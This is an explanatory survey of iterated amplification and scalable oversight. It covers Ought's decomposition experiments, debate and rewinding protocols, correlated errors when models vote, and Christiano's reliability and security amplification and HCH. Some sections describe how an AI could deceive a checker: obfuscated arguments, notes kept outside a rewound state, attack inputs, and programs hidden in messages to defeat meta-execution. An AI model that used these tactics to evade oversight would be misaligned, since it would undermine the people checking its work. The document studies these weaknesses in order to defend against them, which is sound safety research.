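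The choice of director made a large difference in tests by Gao and colleagues. Across 400 problems of eight kinds, GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5 as director and the small model Qwen3-30b averaged 25.2. Qwen3-30b with a whole team did hardly better than the best model in the pool of assistants, which scored 24.4 working alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 33.1 as director and 23.8 alone, but it did better alone on a file-downloading task. Spending more didn't make up for poor direction, since Qwen3-30b often cost more than a larger model from the same family and did worse. An AI judge found that directors were generally worse at combining results than at dividing the task or assigning the parts. Gao and colleagues didn't report how GPT-5.4 performs alone, so its score doesn't show whether delegation helped it.

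Developers have also begun to train models to direct other agents. In *Kimi K2.5*, Kimi Team (2026) describe a model that divides tasks among subagents it creates as needed. They report that the model can direct up to 100 subagents and finish up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that K2.5's training rewarded good performance, with additional rewards for working in parallel and for finishing. It also reports that K2.5's successor, K2.6, can use up to 300 subagents. It cautions that the results are hard to reproduce because the full details of the training method are not public.

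*E³-Orch* (2026) trains only the director, not the models that carry out its instructions. The training rewards good results, low cost and plans that the other models can execute.

The 2018 procedure also used a model as director for most of its training, since H′ took over from H. But H′ learned by predicting the overseer's choices, so that it would weigh the answers as the overseer did. The director in *E³-Orch* learns whichever way of dividing tasks earns the highest reward. This requires a reliable measure of success, which iterated amplification was meant not to need.

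Results from model-directed systems therefore show that delegation can beat a single model, at least on some tasks and with extra computation, but they don't show that a human director adds anything. The nearest evidence for that comes from another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, on long problems made of interdependent parts. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone, 50.6% when it could write code and call assistants, and 65.6% when the researchers also gave it hints about how to divide the problems. In mathematics, delegating in its own way lowered the model's score from 26% to 5.6%, and the hints raised it to 32%.

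Good advice about how to divide a problem can evidently help a model a lot if it divides the problem badly. But the hints were in the model's instructions from the start. A human overseer would also choose what to ask next based on the answers so far and draw a conclusion from them at the end, and the experiment tested neither.

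## Can hard problems be divided into parts that can be handed out?

In the 2018 experiments and Zhang and colleagues' tests with hints, someone already knew how to divide the problems. A person facing a problem that nobody has solved gets no such help. Amplification therefore assumes that someone who can't solve a task can still divide it into parts whose answers help solve it.

Christiano and colleagues defend this partly by saying that dividing a task is "strictly easier" than solving it without the assistant. This is true in that anyone who can solve the task alone can ignore the assistant, but it doesn't follow that someone who can't solve the task can divide it. They also point to human organisations, which do far better than individuals in many fields.

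### Comparing two transit designs

Their fullest illustration is the comparison of two designs for a city's transit system. The overseer asks narrower questions and then divides those again. A shortened version of the list looks like this:

```
Which design is better?
    How useful is each one?
        Which routes and groups does it serve well or badly?
        How many people will use it?
    What does each one cost?
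        What did comparable projects cost?
        How should immediate costs count against distant ones?
            What would it cost to borrow the money?
            How much do we prefer benefits now to benefits later?
    What could go wrong with each one?
```

Some of the questions near the bottom are ordinary ones, such as what comparable projects cost, which an assistant can find out without knowing anything about the rest of the comparison. A copy of the assistant that has seen the answers should then judge the designs better than one that hasn't.

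Value judgements are needed at the top, where someone weighs usefulness against cost and risk, and also within the question about cost. A design that is cheap to build but expensive to maintain looks better or worse depending on how much people care about costs twenty years away. Christiano and colleagues list "our intrinsic time preferences" as something to evaluate there. If an assistant settles that alone, the total cost it reports to the overseer already depends on a value judgement.

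The division also determines what "better" means, since the task has no external measure of quality. If the overseer's list leaves out noise, the system will ignore noise. Christiano and colleagues give only the list of questions and leave a convincing demonstration to future work.

### People who each see only a piece

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested the assumption with people, because the language models of the time couldn't do open-ended reasoning. It studied factored cognition, which means solving a problem by splitting the thinking into many small pieces, each done by a worker who sees only part of the problem.

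In late 2018, Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI and similar organisations. Most of the questions were reading comprehension exercises from the SAT, the American college admissions test. A participant usually had 90 seconds to answer a question or write subquestions for others. Exercises that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought thought the groups could solve many or all of the exercises with more time, and called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also thought the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

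Ought also tried passing a problem down a line of people. Programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of problems that require both mathematics and code. Each person had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then left notes for the next. The 98 people who signed up spent about 47 hours in total on 40 problems and solved four. One chain reached 41 people and still failed, probably because one line of code was wrong and nobody found it in their ten minutes.

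The score of four out of forty understates how well the relay worked. The average problem received only about 70 minutes of work, and one person working alone might have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Some participants couldn't have solved the problems alone either. Ought didn't think it had learned anything substantial about which ways of dividing a problem work best.

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking people to produce answers and instead had them divide the work of judging answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that producing an answer to any interesting question required an extremely large tree of subquestions, and that judging an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. It adds that if an expert or a trained model can already give good answers, nobody has to reproduce that skill by combining small tasks, as long as the overseer can tell good answers from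 bad.

In the new experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide what a music critic thought of an album. Two experts who had read the whole review gave competing answers. One was honest and the other tried to mislead the judge, but neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question got its own pair of competing answers, and a different judge chose between them in the same way.

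These trees also grew very large. One of the original questions remained unanswered after 22 people had worked on it for more than two months, across 195 assignments. Ought had hoped that participants would discover good strategies by playing, but they mostly found tricks that suited the rules of the game. Ought's own staff also struggled to devise good strategies. Ought acknowledged that it had not shown that the method worked reliably.

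### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) used smaller trees in the next experiment. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and another expert chose quotations to undermine it. Judges who had not read the review each looked at one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The system accepted a claim only if the judges' estimates were high enough for every step.

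| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Evidence clearly helped the judges, but the benefit of dividing the argument further is much less certain. The last two rows differ by a single correct verdict (34 of 49 against 33 of 51), and Ought says the results don't show whether the extra level made a difference. Ought also chose the cut-offs for "likely enough" after seeing the data. With two other settings, accuracy on the deepest trees was 59% and 55%. Ought called the method brittle, mainly because judges disagreed so much about the same step.

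The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which fitted the claim. The full review made it clear that they were immature adults (one was a college graduate, for instance), but the evidence was scattered and hard to fit into a 200-character quotation. In another review, a long paragraph made it clear that the critic liked the film, although no single sentence conveyed much about the film's quality. Both judgements depended on reading the text as a whole, which none of the judges could do.

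The sample probably favoured division too. Ought's own employees wrote the claims, with instructions to choose ones that a two-level tree would support best.

### When models do the pieces

Ought trained GPT-2, an early language model, to divide compound questions into parts and search Google for the answer to each part. One question was which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last. The system answered about 30% of such questions correctly. EleutherAI, an open research group, found that GPT-3 could solve some arithmetic problems only when they were broken into parts.

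Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries until only one was left. People could judge each summary without having read the book. The final summaries were sensible, and about 5% matched the quality of summaries written by humans. But the researchers divided the books by length, which works for any text, so the experiment shows little about whether people can find a way to divide a hard problem.

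In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert and colleagues at Ought used trial and error to look for ways to divide a task. They examined where a chain of model calls went wrong, then divided the failing step further or gave it more context. Accuracy at describing the placebo in a clinical trial rose from 25% to 65%, and accuracy on questions about research papers rose from 38% to 69%. Having correct answers helped them find the failing steps, but an overseer wouldn't have those answers for a task beyond human scale.

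In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a model to split flawed programs into parts that people could repair quickly. In 177 hours of trials, non-experts with this help solved a third more problems, worked 3.3 times faster and matched experts who had no help. This is good evidence that dividing a problem well can raise people above their usual level. But the problems had clear tests of success, and the participants were repairing a model's attempted solutions.

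Lead agents built on today's much stronger models decide how to divide each request as it comes, though Tran and Kiela's results suggest that a single agent often does as well with the same amount of computation. Dividing work still matters when a person has to check it and there is too much to check all at once.

### Is finding the division most of the work?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks people are bad at dividing most of the problems that matter. In 2022 he called his argument deliberately one-sided and said his considered opinion was kinder, but it remains a serious challenge. He argues that companies have every reason to divide work well, yet anyone who has worked in one knows how badly they do it. He accepts that production lines work, but there somebody has already found a good way to divide the work and specified what each station must pass to the next. He thinks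 good divisions and specifications are scarce, and that adding workers doesn't supply them.

Wentworth gives the example of a business owner who needs a contract but doesn't know the law. Her lawyer does, but doesn't know what she wants. He expects that an owner who is also a lawyer would write a much better contract than the two of them would together. People have faced this problem for centuries, with plenty of money at stake, and have no general solution.

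Wentworth and Christiano draw opposite conclusions from the same human organisations, partly because they compare them with different things. Christiano's comparison is with one person working alone. The owner and her lawyer will probably write a better contract than the owner would alone, and the training loop needs only a small improvement of that kind in each round. Wentworth compares organisations with one person who understands everything. That comparison matters if developers can train a model by other means to handle the whole problem at once, because people would then have reason to use that model instead of the amplified one. He adds that alignment would require dividing a great many subproblems, and that failing to divide even one could spoil the result.

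Defenders of amplification reply that copies of a model share a goal and have no office politics. Wentworth answers that most bureaucrats are also trying to help. He has seen plenty of coordination problems at start-ups of about twenty people who mostly wanted the same thing. He is more sympathetic to the reply that developers can design an elaborate method of cooperation once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. If this is why amplification will succeed where companies fail, he says, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it on people now.

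Part of the difficulty is tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully put into words. In hardware design, the best solution to a problem with a laser is sometimes to change the software. An engineer who knows both may see this at once, but a laser specialist given a self-contained subquestion has no reason to think of it, and the person who wrote the subquestion didn't know software was relevant. For this reason, members of real design teams constantly explain things to each other until they all understand much of the same material.

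Ought's approach avoids some of this because the overseer divides only the work of checking the assistant's answer. Developers can train the assistant on the whole task, so that it picks up skills nobody can describe. But the overseer then has to check conclusions that depend on skills the overseer lacks.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

In 2020, Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, described another problem with this kind of checking, which is that arguments can be obfuscated. In an obfuscated argument, every step looks sound but the conclusion is false, and even an honest expert who knows it's false can't find the bad step.

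Suppose, for example, that an assistant claims a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A number that isn't prime must have a factor between 2 and its square root, so the assistant divides that range into a thousand intervals and asserts that each one contains no factor. The logic is valid, and 999 of the assertions are true. A computer can show in seconds that the number isn't prime, but no publicly known method can find the factors of a well-chosen number of this size in a practical amount of time. An honest opponent therefore knows that one of the assertions is false but can't tell which.

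The opponent could win this dispute by running the quick test in front of the judge. But in a scientific dispute, the opponent may have only a trained sense that the conclusion is wrong, which the judge can't check.

Checking the steps separately wouldn't help, even with honest checkers. If the factor is equally likely to be in any interval, each of a thousand checkers can truthfully report that their own step is 99.9% likely to be correct. An overseer who treats every report as confirmation that the step is correct will wrongly conclude that the number is prime.

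Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offer a way around this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability of each subclaim but doesn't have to say which are false. The prover then picks an estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the example, the estimator can answer 99.9% every time. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't show that any estimate is wrong. The conclusion needs all thousand subclaims to be true, so the small doubts together are enough to undermine it.

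Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent if the arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion. This condition excludes some good arguments as well as bad ones. Even if the number were prime, an honest prover couldn't establish it with the thousand intervals and would have to find another argument. For some true claims, a prover may not be able to find any stable argument.

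Debate also assumes that one of the two AIs argues for the correct answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and uses a single AI that may be trying to deceive. The checker saves the AI's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The AI can't adjust its later answers to fit its earlier ones, because each rewind erases its record of them.

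The method applies to a calculation with steps fixed in advance, some of which use a human judgement or a database. One example is deciding which laws a company has broken from hundreds of pages of records. The AI commits to an answer for each judgement, and the checker uses rewinding to confirm that those answers lead to the stated result. The checker then picks a few of the answers at random and obtains the real judgements to compare.

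A few are enough if the calculation is robust, so that its result stays the same unless more than a fraction ε of the judgements change. A false result must then rest on more than that fraction of false judgements, and k random checks all miss them with a probability of at most

(1 − ε)ᵏ.

If 1% of the judgements in a calculation are wrong, 300 random checks will miss all the errors less than 5% of the time, whether the calculation contains ten thousand judgements or ten million.

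In a test where a small image classifier replaced the human, Guan and colleagues ran calculations that called the classifier up to 67 million times. The checker called it only about 76 times, with at most about a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. By the formula above, 76 calls can give that reliability only if a false result requires roughly three in ten judgements to be wrong. The checker also needs time for the rest of the protocol, and it saved time overall only in calculations with more than about seven million calls. That threshold excludes the time for a one-time preparation step for each calculation.

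Rewinding would not help with the argument about the prime number, where only one assertion in a thousand is false. The checker would need about 3,000 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding it, which is more than checking every assertion once. The guarantee also fails if the AI can store information somewhere that the checker doesn't rewind. For example, an AI agent could leave itself notes about earlier questions in an outside file. Because someone has to write out the calculation beforehand, the method can confirm that the AI followed a division faithfully, but it can't help anyone find a good one.

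Neither approach covers a conclusion that depends on a single judgement. In the transit comparison, errors in a few estimated journey times would probably leave the result unchanged, but an error about whether a tunnel will flood could reverse it.

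## Do mistakes add up or cancel out when work is delegated?

Every step an overseer delegates is another chance for error, and a single error can change the final decision. For example, one wrong judgement about a tunnel could reverse the choice between two transit plans. But copies of an AI assistant are easy to make, so the overseer can also have several of them do the same step and compare their answers. Whether a large system is more or less reliable than a single copy depends mainly on how often the copies make the same mistake.

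### How errors multiply and how a vote removes them

Suppose that each step of a task goes wrong with probability e, that mistakes at different steps are independent, and that the result is right only if all n steps are right. The chance of success is then

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1%, a task of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time.

Now suppose that three copies do each step and the system takes the majority answer. In the worst case, copies that err always give the same wrong answer, so the step goes wrong whenever at least two of them err. If they err independently, the probability of this is

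3e²(1 − e) + e³.

For an error rate of 1%, this comes to about 0.03%, so the system makes about a thirtieth of the mistakes by doing three times the work. The chance of getting through 100 steps rises to 97%.

Voting helps less if the copies share some of their errors. Suppose that a fifth of the errors have a cause that affects every copy, such as an ambiguous instruction. All three copies then give the same wrong answer on 0.2% of steps. The remaining errors still mostly cancel, but the chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake falls to about 80%. Adding more copies hardly helps, because they would misread the instruction too.

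| Who does each step | Errors per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Three copies, independent errors | 0.03% | 97% | 74% |
| Three copies, a fifth of errors shared | 0.22% | 80% | 11% |
| Any number of copies, a fifth of errors shared | at least 0.20% | at most 82% | at most 14% |

Mistakes partly cancel out in some tasks, such as when the overseer needs the average of many estimates of passenger numbers on different routes, because some estimates are too high and others too low. If 100 estimates are independent and right on average, the typical error of their average is a tenth of a single estimate's. But if every copy overestimates by 20%, the average will also be 20% too high.

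### Reliability amplification

In 2016, Christiano coined the term "reliability amplification" for the problem of combining copies that usually work into a more reliable system. He worried more about a copy that stops trying to help than about slips in arithmetic. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines that on one day in a million he has an irresistible urge to watch the world burn, and asks how a group of his copies could reduce that rate to one day in a billion.

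He suggests a more elaborate vote, in which three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then approves any number of the proposals, and the system picks at random from those with the most approvals. If each copy turns bad with a small probability ε, the chance that two of the three do is about 3ε². When only one is bad, the result depends on whether the other two can recognise good proposals better than chance.

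Iterated amplification needs a step that restores reliability, because each round can make the system less reliable. Suppose the overseer relies on ten copies, and one bad copy is enough to ruin the result. If each copy is bad 0.1% of the time, the combined system fails about 1% of the time. If a vote among three such systems works perfectly whenever two of them are good, the failure rate drops to about 0.03%, which is lower than the 0.1% for a single copy at the start. But if each copy starts out bad 5% of the time, the combined system fails 40% of the time, and the vote only reduces this to 35%. With these numbers, repeated rounds improve reliability only if the starting failure rate is below about 0.35%, and above that each round makes it worse.

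Voting is also harder when there are many good answers. Ten good copies asked to plan someone's week may produce ten different plans, none with a majority. Christiano gives the example of a copy that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. Unless the good copies can agree on something, the group cannot reduce the 1% chance of a bad answer.

A sequence of decisions is harder still. Adopting one copy's first move may commit the group to a plan that only that copy understands, so nobody else can take over if that copy later fails. The discussion also takes time that the copies could have spent on the task. The method assumes that a bad copy isn't much cleverer than the good ones, because a much cleverer copy could talk them into something whose danger they can't see. Using copies of one model helps with this, since they are all about equally capable.

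*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* presents a later method of combining models, in which the system can abstain from answering. Its guarantees hold as long as an adversary controls fewer than half of the models. They also depend on how much the good models' possible answers overlap, so the problem of agreeing on one good answer out of many comes up again. The paper does not explain where the good models come from.

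### Mistakes that copies share

A vote improves an answer only if the right answer is the most likely one on that particular question. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. A majority of three copies is right 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 copies is right about 2% of the time. Even a model with excellent average accuracy can have some questions on which voting makes it less accurate.

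*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the general result that, as the number of samples from one model grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one. Voting can still improve accuracy a lot on open-ended problems, where there are many ways to go wrong. For example, if a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all different, the right answer easily wins the vote.

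Asking the same model many times and averaging its answers removes its random errors but not its consistent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures the two separately, using questions that ask for a rough estimate of some quantity. When copies of one model answered the same question, their deviations from the group's average were almost independent, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Averaging many answers removes those deviations, but the average itself can be far from the truth, and every copy shares that error.

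Different models also tend to err on the same questions and in the same direction, which limits how much mixing them can help. Across 15 small models, the average errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.83. A few questions about extremely large or small quantities inflate that figure, and without their influence it is between 0.60 and 0.69. In one set of tests, none of 4,928 mixtures of models did significantly better than the best team of copies of a single model.

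Tests of factual knowledge show the same thing. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some overlap is inevitable when there are only a few wrong options, but the shared errors still weakened voting. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting provides no way to identify which one.

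A standard formula converts correlation into an equivalent number of independent voters. If N voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.4, nine voters are worth about two, and no number of voters is worth more than 2.5. This is roughly what *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports for a panel of nine models that judged other models' answers. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and its accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points lower than it would have been if the nine had erred independently. *SLMJury* (2026) tried every panel of three that could be drawn from its five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best judge alone, which needed a third of the computation.

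There is also evidence that the problem grows as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would predict. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If they match on 91% instead, they have covered half the distance from 82% to complete agreement, which gives a similarity of

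(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. They found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

This matters for checking as well as voting. When Goel and colleagues had models mark each other's answers without a key, the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

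*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. The study of rough estimates found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families, so it is unclear whether choosing assistants from several companies makes their errors much more independent. People may make mistakes on different questions than models do, in which case a check by a person is more useful than a check by another copy of the model.

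Most of these tests used multiple-choice questions or simple right-or-wrong verdicts, so they are weaker evidence about long pieces of work. Better models also make fewer mistakes, so a rising correlation doesn't mean they are less reliable. In the table above, even an unlimited number of copies can't get the error rate below 0.2%. A single copy of a better model that errs on 0.2% of steps would do just as well, even if all its copies made the same mistakes.

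### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked very well on at least one task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks without a mistake. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves has essentially no chance of finishing. In earlier tests, leading models working alone failed with more than five or six disks.

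Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to fresh copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. The copies voted until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a copy is right with probability p and there is only one wrong answer in the running, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

A small increase in k, the required lead, can greatly raise the chance of completing every move without an error. If copies are right 99% of the time, a lead of three votes at each step gives a 34% chance. A lead of four gives 99% and takes little more than four calls per step. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a lead of five would be enough for a 90% chance on a task of a billion steps. GPT-4.1 mini made mistakes less than 1% of the time on this puzzle, and a lead of three was enough for the system to make every move correctly.

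The puzzle suited this method unusually well. Every copy received the strategy in its instructions, so none had to discover it or work out how to divide the task. Beyond that, a copy needed only the position of the disks and the previous move. Each step had one right answer, so the system could count votes by matching identical answers. The steps were about equally hard, however many disks there were. Because the researchers could work out the correct moves beforehand, they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose k accordingly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, and they describe their result as a test of carrying out a plan rather than devising one.

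The copies' errors were also close to independent. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, two separate runs had no mistakes in common. But over the full million steps, a few were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Copies whose reasoning had gone wrong tended to write very long answers or use the wrong format, so the system discarded such answers before counting votes. With a looser filter, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than chance would explain. Meyerson and colleagues warn that in a long task, one step with an abnormally high error rate can make the whole process fail.

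### Inputs that someone chose to mislead

An adversary can also cause mistakes deliberately, by looking for inputs on which a model fails and using them. The research organisation FAR.AI stated in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that all machine learning systems of the time were vulnerable to such attacks, and that this posed serious problems for existing alignment proposals.

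Christiano points out that if a clever argument would persuade one copy of him to sabotage the group's work, it would also persuade ten copies. Voting among the copies is therefore no defence. He calls any input that makes a copy stop cooperating an "attack". Security amplification is the problem of combining copies into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

His solution is to make sure that no copy ever sees a whole attack. In *Universality and security amplification*, he measures the complexity of a question by how unlikely someone would be to come up with it when choosing questions at random. If the probability is μ, the complexity is −log₂ μ, so a one-in-a-million question has a complexity of about 20. The argument then runs as follows:

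1. The simplest attack on a single copy has some complexity, k.
2. The group divides every question at least as complex as k into simpler ones, until all the pieces are below k.
3. No piece can then be an attack, so every copy keeps cooperating.
4. If a group of cooperating copies also cooperates as a whole, an attack on the group must be more complex than k.
5. Treating the group as a single copy and repeating the process raises the limit again.

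Subquestions tend to be simpler because many different questions lead to them. Someone might ask when an event happened to decide whether it helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. The subquestion is therefore easier to arrive at by chance than either original. Christiano estimates that if each question has 16 subquestions, each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about the original, so that someone who saw only the subquestion would have at most about a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original. He expects a better definition of complexity to replace this one.

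The argument also depends on simple questions being safe, which people could test. Christiano estimates that ten people could generate two million questions a year, and that deliberately looking for attacks could make these equivalent to 100 million (10⁸) random ones. He would be surprised if this turned up an attack on a careful, well-informed human. He feels fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions and unsafe relying on 10³⁰, and doesn't know where in between the attacks would begin. These figures are guesses about a human. A model trained to imitate that human may have weaknesses of its own, and Christiano accepts that security amplification can't remove those.

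### Meta-execution

He proposed dividing questions this finely through a method called meta-execution. The system stores a question as a tree of short messages, each of which can contain pointers to other messages. A copy sees a little text and some pointers, but not the messages they point to. It can open a pointer, ask another copy about the message, or reply. For instance, a copy judging an argument might have to decide how to find out whether the message at pointer [3] follows from those at [1] and [2] without reading any of them.

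Christiano illustrates this with a copy that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, no copy has to read the whole phrase. One copy receives a list of three pointers, each to a copy that has seen a single word and can answer questions about it, and together the copies work out what the phrase means. An attacker now has to write something that causes the copies to produce the phrase themselves, and the copies can make this harder by varying their wording at random.

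A misleading argument is harder to make harmless than a phrase, because somebody eventually has to judge whether the argument is sound. Christiano hoped that copies could judge it by a general procedure they trust more than their immediate reaction. He later added that meta-execution clearly can't provide security on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

Dividing questions this finely also makes the system lose skills that depend on tacit knowledge, such as translation. If no copy is allowed to see a whole French sentence, the translation gets worse. Christiano writes that after enough rounds, the system may have no knowledge of French and may only be able to suggest a dictionary. He was willing to give up such skills as long as the system could still learn to use outside sources, including human experts.

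Critics of meta-execution argue that protecting each copy may not protect the system. Copies that can follow pointers, store symbols and apply simple rules can together run any computer program. An attacker could therefore hide a program in a message and get the copies to carry it out one small step at a time. Each copy would do something harmless, such as replacing one symbol with another, but the system as a whole would produce whatever output the attacker wanted. This closely resembles return-oriented programming, a computer security attack in which an attacker who can't add code to a program makes it run fragments of its own code in a new order.

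The designers could try to build a system that can't run arbitrary programs, but that is hard to do if the system must be flexible enough to answer all sorts of questions. They could also hope that such messages are hard to find. But a copy that sees only two symbols and a rule has no reason to be suspicious, even though it might notice that the message looks like a program if it saw the whole thing.

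## How far could delegation go in principle?

Some problems might be unsolvable however much one delegates, even if overseers could divide questions well and no copy made a mistake. Researchers look for such limits by studying an idealised system called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) defines the limit of delegation using a man called Hugh, who has a machine that answers questions. The machine gives the answer Hugh would give if he could consult the machine. So Hugh is consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Nobody could build this, but the definition is precise, and Christiano considered it the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment".

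The definition doesn't guarantee that Hugh gets an answer. If he passes on every question unchanged, so do his copies, and nobody does any work. In a comment on the post, Vaniver described a strategy that avoids this, in which Hugh answers the questions he can and breaks up the rest. If he could prove a conjecture using three lemmas, he asks a copy to prove each lemma, and any copy who can't do so breaks its lemma up further. The copies can't see each other's work, so they might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

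HCH can also have more than one solution. If Hugh simply repeats whatever the machine tells him, "yes" and "no" both fit the definition. Another commenter worried about an answer that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't unique if chains of questions can go on forever, and that someone would have to rule out bad solutions. One way to end the chains is to give each question a number, give its subquestions a number one lower, and forbid anyone who receives a question numbered zero from asking more.

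HCH is then a finite tree. If everyone asks ten subquestions and the tree has six levels below Hugh, the number of human steps is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁶ = 1,111,111.

At an hour per step and 2,000 working hours a year, this is about 556 years of work. But no chain from top to bottom includes more than seven people, so if everyone asked all their questions at once, they could finish in about seven hours.

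### How amplification approaches HCH

Amplification builds the tree one level at a time. If distillation copied the combined system perfectly, the assistants would develop like this:

```
A₁ = H working alone
A₂ = Amplify(H, A₁)    H with helpers who work alone
A₃ = Amplify(H, A₂)    H with helpers who have helpers
```

The seventh assistant in this sequence would match the tree of 1,111,111 steps. Christiano's *Capability amplification* argues that, under some simple assumptions, the sequence approaches a system that is very similar to HCH and that further amplification doesn't change. If that system can't do something, more rounds won't help. People can also look for limits without using any AI, because if nobody can find a way for copies of a person to do a task together, nobody can design an amplification procedure that does it.

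Systems trained in practice might fall well short of this. *Humans Consulting HCH* also defines versions that developers could build, including one in which an algorithm predicts what a human would say after consulting that same algorithm. Such a system can't be more capable than the underlying algorithm, and Christiano guessed that it would probably be less capable. He was more hopeful about a version that uses reinforcement learning to maximise the human's evaluation.

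### Weak and strong HCH

In weak HCH, a copy receives a question in words, replies in words and disappears, so Hugh can't ask it a follow-up question. Nobody can pass on more than they can write out.

Strong HCH removes both restrictions by letting members keep references to one another and put them in messages. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains how this works. Hugh starts with a reference, @1, to a copy that has not yet received any messages. When he sends the copy a question, he gets a reply and a new reference, @2, to the copy as it is after that exchange. He can continue the conversation through @2, or return to @1 and ask something else. He can also send @2 to a third member, who can question that copy directly.

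Suppose a group of copies has read a 500-page legal file. In weak HCH, they have to summarise it, and any detail they leave out is lost to the copies above them. In strong HCH, they can report that copy @7 knows about the leases and copy @8 about the debts. Those copies may hold references to other copies, so a short message can give access to any amount of text.

Ought lists as a drawback that humans don't behave like the stored data this scheme requires. Nobody can return a person to the state she was in before a conversation, the way developers can with a model whose state they have saved.

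Strong HCH also makes the human's role less clear. If the assistant is already more capable than the overseer, the overseer might do best by repeatedly consulting the same copy until it solves the problem.

### Reachability and obstructions

To describe how far amplification can get from a given starting point, Christiano considers all the policies that developers could run efficiently, such as those that a ten-layer neural network can carry out. One policy is at least as good as another if people would be at least as happy with it in any situation likely to arise. Policy C is *reachable* from policy A if either of these holds:

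- Amplify(H, A) is at least as good as C.
- A can reach another policy in the class, B, and B can reach C.

In the permutation task from the 2018 experiments, for example, a policy that handles exponents up to 63 is reachable in three rounds from one that handles exponents up to 7. Ideally, every policy in the class would be reachable from one that does nothing.

An *obstruction* divides the class of policies into a lower and an upper part, so that no policy in the lower part can be amplified into one as good as any policy in the upper part. If amplification can't reach some policies, an obstruction separates them from the rest. Christiano wanted researchers to look for better amplification procedures and for obstructions at the same time, until the two matched, which would show exactly how far amplification can go.

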